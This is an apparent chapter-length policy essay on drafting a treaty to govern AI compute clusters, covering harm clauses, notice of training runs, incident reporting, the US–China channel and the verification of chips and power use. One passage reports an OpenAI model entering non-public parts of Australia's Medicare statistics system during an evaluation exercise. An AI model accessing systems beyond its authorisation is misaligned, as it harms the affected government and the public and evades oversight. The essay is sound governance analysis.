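The 200 institutions testing the frontier model for vulnerabilities might have gained the most. If the treaty counted defensive testing as an essential use, they could have kept working under supervision. O would object that skilled testers are also the people best able to exploit a flaw, so the treaty should require them to be approved by name in advance.

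### Three ways to prohibit harm

A drafter can require care, ban particular activities or limit the size of what a state may run. The duty of care is the most familiar:

> *Illustrative clause on care:* Each upstream State shall take all reasonable measures within its assigned tasks to prevent a cluster from causing significant harm in another State, including the loss of data, money or essential services.

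This wording covers new dangers without amendment, but after an attack D has to show what O should have done differently. A list of minimum measures, such as customer checks and records, would help with known risks, but O and D would still argue about anything the list left out.

A ban would spare D that argument. Two academics, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, have proposed limits that a drafter could use, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly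 endorsed the proposals, but part of them translates easily into a clause:

> *Illustrative clause on banned activities:* No AI system running on a cluster shall attack the nuclear command, energy, payment or health systems of another Party without a human decision. The upstream States are responsible for any breach, regardless of the care they took.

The second sentence is necessary because courts tend to turn strict wording back into a duty of care. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states' "responsibility to ensure" that mining companies obey the rules was an obligation of due diligence. D wants the second sentence because it is meant to prevent that reading, and O will resist it for the same reason. "A human decision" also needs a definition. Jiang asks for a shared meaning of "meaningful human control", since two governments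 could otherwise use the same phrase for very different degrees of autonomy.

Few dangers are clear enough for a treaty to ban. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists four that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. A treaty could describe the first two as acts. Persuasion is much harder to define, because a government could call a foreign newspaper manipulative for criticizing it. Unpredictability is a property of a system, so a ban on it would leave everyone unsure what they had to stop doing.

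A limit on scale is the easiest of the three to check, but it does little against cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only a few dozen chips to run a model. It works well for the river:

> *Illustrative clause on scale:* The campus shall not evaporate more than 2 per cent of the river's flow.

At full power the campus evaporates about 0.42 cubic metres of water per second, so it could run normally as long as the river carried at least 21 cubic metres per second. If a drought cut the flow to four cubic metres per second, the limit would be 0.08, about a fifth of the campus's normal use. H would have to reduce the load to roughly 190 megawatts or have the company install cooling that uses no water. D's farmers would not have to prove harm, because a flow gauge and a water meter would show whether the campus had exceeded the limit.

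The treaty for the campus should therefore use numerical limits for water and electricity, a very short list of bans, and a duty of care for everything else. D should not trade the duty of care for a longer list of bans, because its drafters cannot foresee what models will do in ten years.

### Notice of new sites and large training runs

The *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997) has the most detailed notice procedure that a drafter can borrow. Its Articles 11 to 19 cover planned measures such as dams and canals. States must exchange information about the effects of their plans. A state whose project may have significant adverse effects on others must notify them before it builds or permits the project and send them its technical data and any impact assessment.

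*Article 13* of the UN Watercourses Convention gives the notified states six months to study the plan and reply, and another six if the evaluation is especially difficult. The project may not start during this period without their consent. If nobody replies, it may go ahead, subject to the general rules on fair use and harm. If a notified state objects, it must explain why, and the two sides negotiate in good faith. The objecting state can ask for another six-month pause. After that, the builder may proceed without agreement, much as France could in *Lac Lanoux*.

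Under another article, a state that suspects its neighbour of planning a project without notice can demand notice if it gives documented reasons. A further article allows a state to start a project at once if public health, public safety or an equally important interest makes it extremely urgent. The state must then formally declare the urgency, send its data and consult promptly.

The periods add up to as much as 18 months, or about four and a half times the 122 days that xAI took to build the first phase of Colossus. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention notes that the International Law Commission considered a general standard before settling on a fixed period. A compute treaty should also fix the number of days, because states could argue about a "reasonable" time until the building was finished. A drafter could keep the order of the steps and shorten each one:

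| Step | Watercourses Convention | New campus | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest time for notice | Before the state permits the project | With the application for a grid connection | While the company prepares the run |
| Time to reply | 6 months | 45 days | 14 days |
| Extension | 6 months | 30 days | None |
| Pause for consultation | 6 months | 45 days | 14 days |
| Longest total | 18 months | 120 days | 28 days |

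> *Illustrative clause on planned measures:* Before a new cluster or a training run above 10^26 FLOP begins, the responsible upstream State shall notify every State that the cluster or run may significantly affect, and shall observe the periods in the annex.

For a campus that takes two years to build, 120 days is about a sixth of the construction time. A smaller site can go up in 120 days, so notice should accompany the application for a grid connection. H usually receives that application before the company pours concrete, when D can still ask for a different cooling system.

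The threshold for training runs, 10^26 FLOP, is the lower end of the range that GCSP's article suggests for international use, 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10^26 as a reference point, and a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same level. The 28 days are close to a review period the US government has considered. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give them up to 30 days with the most advanced models before release. That review would happen after training, so O might reject a second delay before training.

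If the delay left the campus idle for 28 days, the company would lose about $940 million, assuming its 700,000 H100-equivalents would otherwise have earned $2 an hour each. The company should therefore give notice while the chips are still busy with earlier work. O will also worry that rivals will learn from the notice how large the next model will be. D needs only a broad range for the run's size, along with the start date, the expected load on the grid, and a promise that the run will not displace the hospitals' reserved chips.

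The Convention's rule on suspected projects would help D with buildings, which it can see on satellite images, but not with training runs. For urgent cases, the drafter should copy the Convention's wording on public health and safety and add that commercial competition does not make a case urgent, because every AI company believes it needs to move quickly.

### Chinese data on the Mekong

If O stays outside the treaty, it may still send D useful notices voluntarily, as the Mekong shows. China has built a chain of large dams on the upper river. It voted against the UN Watercourses Convention in 1997 and does not belong to the Mekong River Commission, whose members are Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam, but it has agreed to share data with the commission. From 2002 the data covered water levels and rainfall at two stations during the flood season, and in 2020 China extended this to the whole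 year.

Flood forecasters downstream can use this data, and China gains little by withholding it. Data on planned dam operations is more sensitive. On 5 January 2021, China told the commission that it was cutting the flow from its Jinghong dam by nearly half until 24 January for work on power lines. The river had already dropped by 31 December. Fishermen and farmers in Thailand saw the change before the commission received the notice, and China broke no treaty duty by sending it late.

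D could likewise expect a friendly O outside the treaty to give fairly reliable notice of things it loses nothing by revealing, but late notice or none of its own decisions. D would also be less able to check O's notices. A river gauge exposed the late notice at Jinghong within days, but D has no equivalent for detecting a theft of weights. D should welcome voluntary notices but not treat them as a substitute for treaty duties when it decides whether its hospitals can safely rely on the campus. The parties could also withhold their own incident warnings from O unless it sends comparable ones.

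### Accidents and the 72-hour window

After Chernobyl, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which places a legally binding duty on its parties to report nuclear accidents. It entered into force on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations. The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another state's safety.

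The facilities covered by the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text from the Centre for International Law) include reactors "wherever located". The notification duty applies to a state's own facilities and to those of persons or companies under that state's jurisdiction or control. Similar wording in a compute treaty would cover both H, as host, and O, as the operator's home state.

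Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the state responsible for an accident must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the states that the accident may physically affect. It gives them the nature, time and place of the accident, and then any information that would help them limit the damage. The agency passes the notice on to other states and organisations. According to ECOLEX's summary of the convention, parties may also report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have all said they would voluntarily report accidents with their weapons.

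The nuclear convention's "forthwith" sets no deadline, and the state that had the accident judges whether it matters to other states. GCSP's article proposes a fixed window of about 72 hours for AI, as in New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced models. The article argues that this would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The comparison is loose, since the nuclear convention has no such window, but the health rules are closer. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must report a serious one within 24 hours of the assessment, for a total of 72 hours.

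GCSP's article also suggests reporting theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control.

An incident in Australia shows what such a window would and would not achieve. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. The model opened the files on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The delay was 28 times the proposed window,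 even though Australia had joined Pax Silica in December 2025.

Whether OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline depends on when the 72 hours start. If they start at the intrusion, notice was due on 21 June. If they start when the company discovers the intrusion, the deadline could be much later, and EconoTimes gives no date for the discovery. Starting at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for intrusions, because a company that first checked its logs on 8 September could report on 10 September and still be on time.

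The treaty could close this gap by requiring operators to check the records of any AI agent with internet access within 14 days. For the Medicare files, the check would have been due by 2 July and the notice by 5 July, 67 days before the government learned of the incident. With that notice, the government could have fixed the weakness and searched its own systems while the records were fresh.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. The nuclear convention's test would probably have let O stay silent, because a look at health statistics without patient records does not seem significant for another state's safety. GCSP's phrase about behaviour outside intended limits would cover the case, but it would also cover thousands of trivial errors. A narrower rule would name the act:

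> *Illustrative clause on incidents:* An upstream State shall notify without delay every State that a serious incident may affect, and no later than 72 hours after the operator discovered the incident or should have discovered it. Unauthorised entry into another State's government or essential computer systems is always a serious incident.

On the campus, the company would have 24 hours to inform both H and O, and the two governments would have the next 48 hours to assess the incident and warn D. If an attack on D's payment network is still under way, 72 hours is far too long, since the thieves may need only minutes. The words "without delay" cover such cases, and 72 hours is the outer limit. The first notice can be incomplete, because D's banks would rather hear at once that something is wrong than receive a full analysis after the money has gone.

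### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but the arrangement was not yet working in mid-November 2026. It grew out of two meetings between President Trump and President Xi earlier that year. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

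On 20 September, just after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026). China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue and placed them under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

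The presidents approved the channel in Washington later that week. The two governments' statements use nearly identical wording to promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and neither gives further detail (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for a notice or what the notice would contain. In mid-November EconoTimes added that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

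*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no verification or enforcement, and Lonergan does not regard it as arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he instead told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi,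 which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is thin. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are very different commitments. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

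The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly settle the open questions about the incident channel. Three days earlier, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The two sides planned another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

Earlier channels between the United States and China failed for reasons that a drafter can address. An AI dialogue that began in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, said that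 nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has chosen a response, which may take days. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow remit, modelled partly on the two countries' agreement on military safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when both sides see value in them.

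> *Illustrative clause on contact points:* Each Party shall keep a permanent office that receives notices at all hours, and shall acknowledge every notice within two hours. Acknowledging a notice is not an admission of any kind.

The last sentence addresses Freeman's point, since a duty officer can confirm receipt without waiting for the leadership to decide what happened. The clause also gives D an office to call in each of H and O. The US–China channel would not help D even if it worked perfectly, because the two governments have promised warnings only to each other. Australia would have had no right to a warning through that channel when the OpenAI model opened the Medicare files.

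## Monitoring a cluster without exposing its secrets

D can act on a notice from H or O only if it believes the notice, and it has little information of its own to check the notice against. The company knows how many chips are running and what they compute, and H can read the electricity meter, but D sees only the answers that its hospitals, banks and laboratories get back. Verification, which means checking whether a party does what it has promised, has to work on the campus without giving anyone the company's model weights, its other customers' data or O's military secrets.

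### Three claims to check

A monitor has to check that states have declared all their large clusters, that each declared cluster stays within the agreed limits, and that dependent states get the access the treaty promises them. Each check needs different evidence. For example, a satellite can find an undeclared building but can't detect that hospitals in a dependent state are getting worse answers from AI systems.

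Most research is about finding hidden clusters and checking limits on known ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, proposes six layers of evidence for both: security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a flaw in one does not ruin the whole system. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until research advances considerably, but the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

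Promised access has received much less attention. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) covers agreements to share chips and AI systems. It identifies the main obstacle as the risk that the receiving state will misuse what it gets, whereas D worries that the supplier will stop supplying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds almost no work on governing inference, which D's hospitals and banks rely on.

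### Finding undeclared clusters

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can detect the heat of a large site. Governments can use both today without anyone's permission, and D could buy commercial images. But a picture of a warehouse does not show whether there are AI chips inside. Electricity records help narrow the search. A site at the registration threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 14 megawatts, so H's grid company could list every customer that draws at least that much, and inspectors could cross off the steelworks and paper mills.

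A treaty should forbid its parties from obstructing this kind of observation. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, came from treaties between two states. A compute treaty with many parties would have to adapt these clauses.

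Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a group of modest data centres may soon do the work of a large one. Chips also come from very few factories. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that could make reasonably advanced ones in 2023. A register would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, move and disposal, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks such a register is achievable in the near term, and customs data can already reveal suspicious trade routes. The register would miss chips sold before it opened, so each state would first have to declare its existing stock, which inspectors could count.

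Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds limits the distance:

5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres at most

Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. The method could show that the campus's chips have not been moved to another continent, but it might not show whether a particular chip is in H or just across the border in D. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect that key well enough against a government.

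### Counting chips and measuring power

Inspection is the most mature way to check a declared site. Inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and install cameras now, if the treaty gives them entry. They do not have to examine all 700,000 chips. If a share *p* of the register's entries is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 per cent of entries were false, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A small team could read that many serial numbers in a day or two. But checking listed chips does not reveal unlisted ones, so inspectors would also have to walk through the halls and compare what they see with the building's power supply.

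Between visits, meters can show whether the campus is running at its declared scale. Facilities already measure their electricity use, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes tamper-detecting meters that could be added to existing chips. These meters record how much power a chip uses but not what it computes. On a large site, even a substantial training run may not stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model, in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. The campus uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day at full power, so a run like BLOOM's would account for 0.015 per cent of its electricity.

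Software can look for more specific patterns by combining power use with network traffic and the activity of each chip. In tests that Ansari cites, such software identified AI training correctly in 95 per cent of cases, across ten types of model. The tests were in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it. Even with honest users, it could misjudge 50 jobs a day if the campus ran 1,000. That is accurate enough to choose which jobs to examine more closely, but not to accuse anyone.

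Inspectors can get stronger evidence by treating computing time like money in an audit. The company declares every job, and the inspectors check whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden or unannounced run. In 90 days, the campus has about 1.5 billion chip-hours available. The treaty requires notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and at 40 per cent of top speed such a run needs:

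10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That is 4.6 per cent of the total. To rule out an undeclared run of this size, the company would have to account for more than 95 per cent of its computing time. Under the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for 99.95 per cent. A lower threshold therefore makes verification harder, even at a large site.

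Employees may know things that meters don't record. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of rule, and other industries have long experience with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because potential whistleblowers may never learn of a violation that needs only a few loyal people. An engineer on the campus might also break O's secrecy laws by reporting to inspectors in H. Both states would have to protect reports made through the agreed channel, which should accept only evidence of treaty violations.

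### Recording traffic at the site boundary

The company's accounts of its computing time are only useful if the company cannot rewrite them later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world that turns the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

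The inspectors receive only the hashes and their arrival times, while the company keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The company must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic. The inspectors learn whether the records are true without reading the data. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the company can check that the device does not leak anything to them. This arrangement removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, which would be hard to build if each suspected the other of tampering with the factory.

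Random checks are efficient because the number needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the site. Using the same formula as for the register, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one. Suppose the company disguised a training run of 10^26 FLOP as ordinary customer service, and each record covered the same amount of computing time. Then 4.6 per cent of the quarter's records would be false, and about 70 checks would give the same chance of detection. A run of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,000. These figures assume that every check gives a reliable answer.

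Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, all serving customers at full speed, would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The campus is seven times larger, so its drives would cost roughly €158 million. At MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the campus's chips alone would cost about $22 billion, so storage would add less than 1 per cent to that. Better data management could cut the volume considerably.

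Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months, but they want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. It would check the data entering and leaving the campus, not every computation inside, so inspectors would still have to make sure no other connection existed. The answers a model sends to its users could also carry some hidden information, which Cankaya and colleagues regard as the main unsolved problem.

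The design would also create a risk for D, because the stored data would include its patients' scans and citizens' payments. Inspectors would see only hashes, but the company would hold a year or more of medical data in H, where hackers or a court in O might obtain it. D should insist that the company encrypt these records with a key held in D and delete them after a fixed period. D would then have to release the key whenever inspectors selected one of its records.

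### Re-running work in a trusted facility

Inspectors can check training in a similar way. While a model trains, the company regularly saves a copy of its weights and records the data it uses between copies. The inspectors pick two consecutive copies, and a separate facility repeats the training between them, starting from the first. If the result matches the second copy, the company probably did the work it declared. Repeating a thousandth of all the campus's computing work would take about 700 H100-equivalents and one megawatt.

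Both sides must trust the facility that does this, since the weights will pass through it. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties verify together and that reports only agreed results. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, explains the principle, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can be certain that the code, data and result are genuine without seeing the data. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival governments. The facility would also need the same type of chip and settings as the campus, because small rounding differences can change a model's output.

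Ansari classes this kind of proof as a research problem because existing methods are not yet provably secure. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues assumed that training across many sites would become easy, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence services would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to regulate. On these assumptions, they concluded that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. No government has announced an effort on that scale, so the treaty should not depend on such verification being possible by 2030.

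A limit on the connections between chips could help D sooner. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve users but would be inefficient for large-scale training. The 2,000 H100-equivalents reserved for D's hospitals and banks would need 16 such groups. O could then be fairly confident that nobody was using those chips to train a dangerous model, and would have one less reason to interrupt them. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, from March 2026, suggests going further, with chips that can run models but not train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but a determined state might still be able to train on those. Slow connections may also become less of an obstacle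 to training, because developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, according to Ansari.

### Mechanisms built into chips

Monitoring hardware attached to each chip could give the most precise evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. That processor could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip. All parties could inspect the design.

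Estimates of when this could be ready differ widely. Experts consulted for the UN board's brief gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart think that developers could design and test one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Ansari expects mechanisms inside chips to take six to eight years or more, with up to four years for development and another four for sufficiently wide adoption. The estimates differ partly because they concern different mechanisms and scales of use. A treaty for one campus could start with devices attached to existing chips, whereas a worldwide ban on large training runs would need the mechanism in most of the world's AI chips. Ansari also warns that it may be too late at some point between about 2032 and 2036, if chip manufacturing spreads to more countries and no small group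 of states can require the new designs.

No chip can resist every attack by a government with a specialised laboratory. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals used in nuclear inspections. A state could open a few chips without being caught, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving a trace for inspectors to find.

For D, the most interesting part of the design is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. O's company could place an encrypted model on chips in D, which D could use privately but could not copy or strip of its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable, which would protect D better than a written promise. But the design also includes a second processor that may block the chip unless an update is installed every few months. If O alone issued the updates, it could end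 D's access by withholding one. D should accept such chips only if O cannot by itself change the rules for essential services. O could not stop a model that later proved dangerous, so it might agree to this arrangement only for older or narrower models, such as one that reads scans.

### Measuring promised access

D can check its own access without seeing the company's secrets, because it receives the service itself. Since 2011 the American telecommunications regulator has measured broadband speeds with small devices in volunteers' homes, without needing to inspect the providers' networks. A compute treaty could use similar devices in D's hospitals to record each request, the time until an answer arrives, and every failure. The company would keep the same records, so either side could spot a discrepancy.

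D also needs test scans with known diagnoses, because counting requests would not show whether the answers had become worse. Its hospitals would mix these with ordinary scans so that the company could not give them special treatment. If the registered model reads 95 per cent of the test scans correctly, D would need about 800 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 92 per cent, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. At 50 a day, that would take 16 days. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 6,600 scans, or more than four months. The treaty should therefore define a breach as a drop that D can measure in reasonable time, such as three points.

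The banks could do the same with invented payments, some of them fraudulent. Real fraud changes constantly, so a lower score might mean that criminals had found new tricks. The test payments should therefore keep some old patterns for comparison. In both cases an independent laboratory should choose the tests and keep the answers. Otherwise D could choose unusually hard scans to support a complaint, or the company could learn the tests in advance.

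Tests also have to cover capacity that D rarely uses. The 2,000 reserved H100-equivalents are needed only in an emergency, so normal traffic would not reveal whether the company had rented them to someone else. Twice a year, D could send the full emergency load for an hour, with only a day's notice. Each drill would cost the company about $4,000 in lost rent, at $2 an hour per chip, and would let the hospitals practise with their minimum service.

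If a test fails, D has to know whose fault it is. The same test requests should therefore come from a computer inside the campus, from H's side of the border, and from D. If only the requests from D fail, the problem is probably a cable or D's own network. If all of them fail while H's meter shows that the campus has no power, D should raise the matter with H. A hospital in O should also send the same requests. If it still gets good answers while D gets poor ones, D has evidence that someone has broken the rule on equal treatment. O would then have to explain, even though the company might have acted without an order from O.

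### Inspections that start automatically

Someone still has to decide when a failed test or an odd meter reading justifies an inspection. Many treaties leave this to governments, which often prefer not to accuse each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no party did so in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states do not use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

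D has good reason to hesitate because its hospitals depend on O's goodwill. H depends on O for chips. If both suspected the company of hiding a training run, each might wait for the other to complain. With an automatic trigger, the inspectors would be following a rule that O had accepted in advance.

The proposal came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and its details are still undecided. In the Uppsala data, standing inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This supports continuous monitoring backed by visits, but it does not show that automatic triggers work. The main difficulty is false alarms. If software compared the campus's power use with its declared work every hour and was wrong once in 1,000 comparisons, it would raise about nine false alarms a year. With 100 registered sites there would be nearly 900, and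 governments would soon ignore them. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training, so nobody can set the right threshold for an alarm yet.

The trigger should therefore lead to a visit only after the company has had a chance to explain:

> *Illustrative clause on inspection triggers:* If a seal breaks, a meter stops reporting, a registered service fails its tests, or measured power differs from declared work by more than 3 per cent for 24 hours, the operator shall explain within 48 hours. Unless records confirm the explanation, inspectors shall visit within seven days, even if no Party requests it.

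On the campus, 3 per cent is 30 megawatts. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would need about 46 megawatts, which would exceed that amount unless the company counted the power as part of its declared work. A slower or better disguised run might not exceed it, so routine visits and random checks of records would still be necessary.

O could object that a computer error might send foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. The clause reduces that risk by allowing records to resolve an alarm before any inspection. A one-year trial in which alarms led only to questions would show how often the alarms were wrong. The treaty must also say what happens if O tells the company to refuse inspectors entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach.

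### How much each side has to reveal

Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security, since the information that proves compliance may also help an enemy. The UN board adds that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal something of strategic value. On the campus, this conflict is most serious for the model weights.

Inspectors can answer many questions without such information. The chemical weapons treaty lets a site cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen areas, as long as it finds another way to resolve their doubts. On the campus, inspectors would need to read serial numbers and seals, but not screens. The inspectors' equipment should stay in H after the visit so that O can check that it has not recorded anything else.

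Military work is harder to accommodate. O might ask to exempt one hall from inspection because its armed forces use it. If that hall drew 50 megawatts, or 5 per cent of the campus's power, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months. A seemingly small exemption could therefore undo the rule requiring notice of training runs. O should keep its military computing at another site if it can, which fits with Harack and colleagues' listing of separating AI infrastructure from sensitive sites among good practices. If it can't, the treaty should cap the exempt hall's power at a few megawatts and let inspectors check the meter and cables from outside.

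Monitoring can also give one state too much power over another. A chip that reports its location can be made to stop working in the wrong country, and a chip that needs a licence to run can stop when the licence expires. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist such remote control, especially by a single government. D should ask for meters that cannot switch anything off. If the parties want a device that can both monitor chips and switch them off, several parties should have to approve each shutdown.

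Both American and Chinese researchers are working on these problems. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for records that reveal tampering and for cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights or data. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

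The most direct joint effort is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into specific claims that each can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the ordinary sense of these words, oversight covers inspections and interviews, proof covers hashes and repeated computations, and infrastructure covers special chips or jointly built data centres. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a common framework, though neither government has committed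 to it.

The three approaches suit different stages of a treaty. Oversight can begin when the campus opens, but it requires O to let people inside. Proof reveals less, but the devices need testing first. Infrastructure might eventually reduce the need for visits, though its cost makes sense only if the parties expect the treaty to last. Scher and Thiergart similarly write that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. O can choose between admitting more inspectors now and paying for better devices later, but the treaty should not let it refuse both.

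### What H, O and D would each see

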